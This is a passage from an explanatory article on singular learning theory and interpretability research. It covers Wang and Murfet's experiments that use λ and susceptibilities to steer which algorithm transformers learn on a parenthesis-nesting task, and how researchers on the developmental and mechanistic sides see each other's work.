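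Wang and Murfet used a task from earlier work, in which small transformers decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers are equal. They tested networks on the missing strings. A network that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 1, while one that only counts accepts them and scores 0.

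Since both algorithms fit the training data, SLT predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that affected the two algorithms differently. They then designed two new training sets, each with extra strings of one type. Both algorithms reject all the extra strings, so the new data do not directly show the network which rule to use.

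The first type was almost nested, meaning correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. In 15 networks, Wang and Murfet confirmed that the new data raised the nesting algorithm's estimated λ but barely changed the counting algorithm's, so they expected more networks to learn to count.

The second type had almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet chose it to raise the λ of the counting algorithm. Instead, λ fell for both algorithms, but it fell more for nesting, so nesting was still favoured.

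They then trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean score on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction. The first is decisive, because all 100 networks learned to count. The second is less certain, because the 100 networks combined ten random seeds with ten orderings of the data and so were not fully independent.

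The experiment doesn't show that training follows the posterior closely. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a difference of 1 in λ would make one algorithm 10,000 times as probable as the other in the posterior, but training on the original data produced a mixture of both. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the posterior and ordinary training remains a hypothesis.

λ may also not be the reason the method works. Strings that are hard for one algorithm could slow down its learning and give the other a head start, whatever happens to λ. A useful control would be to add strings that are equally hard for a network to learn but leave the difference in λ unchanged. Wang and Murfet also inferred each network's algorithm from its answers, not from its weights, so they did not link λ to a circuit.

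Wang and Murfet tried a related method on the induction circuit, using the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used susceptibilities to identify tokens that complete a repeated sequence, then changed how much these tokens counted in the loss. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero. When it was four, they formed earlier, and a network often had three of them instead of one or two. Finding the relevant tokens with susceptibilities is the more informative result, since a network can hardly be expected to learn a pattern that training doesn't reward it for predicting.

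### How the two schools describe each other

SLT researchers now describe circuit analysis both as a check on their work and as a method they might replace. Wang and colleagues used ablations to confirm their findings from λ, but hoped that λ would eventually make detailed analysis of each head unnecessary. In Wang and Murfet's view, mechanistic interpretability mostly studies a network's state, meaning its activations on a given input, while susceptibilities show how the network's structure responds to changes in the data.

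The two approaches find some of the same structure. Wang and Murfet cite a study that grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a small Pythia model. Half the groups matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model.

Barez and colleagues, writing from the mechanistic interpretability side, describe the match between changes in λ and known events in training as the central result of developmental interpretability. They object that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers detect a change in λ after training and match it to a known event, and no one has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened. They make the same criticism of circuit-based progress measures, so the objection doesn't favor either approach.

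They also describe the main goal of developmental interpretability as explaining how networks develop, rather than predicting or changing what they learn. *Patterning* appeared ten months earlier and does not fit that description. It also made its prediction in advance, although it predicted which algorithm a network would learn, not when.

The aims of mechanistic interpretability are changing too. The interpretability team at Anthropic, where the superposition model originated, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and towards work likely to improve AI safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

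Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a third view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want a quantitative theory of how networks learn, and they consider developmental interpretability an attempt at the same goal with different tools. Mechanistic interpretability, in their view, is still largely qualitative and studies networks at a different level of abstraction. They compare the relationship between a theory of learning and mechanistic interpretability to that between physics and biology. The theory could explain why circuits form and test assumptions such as the claim that features are directions, while circuit research supplies phenomena for the theory to explain.
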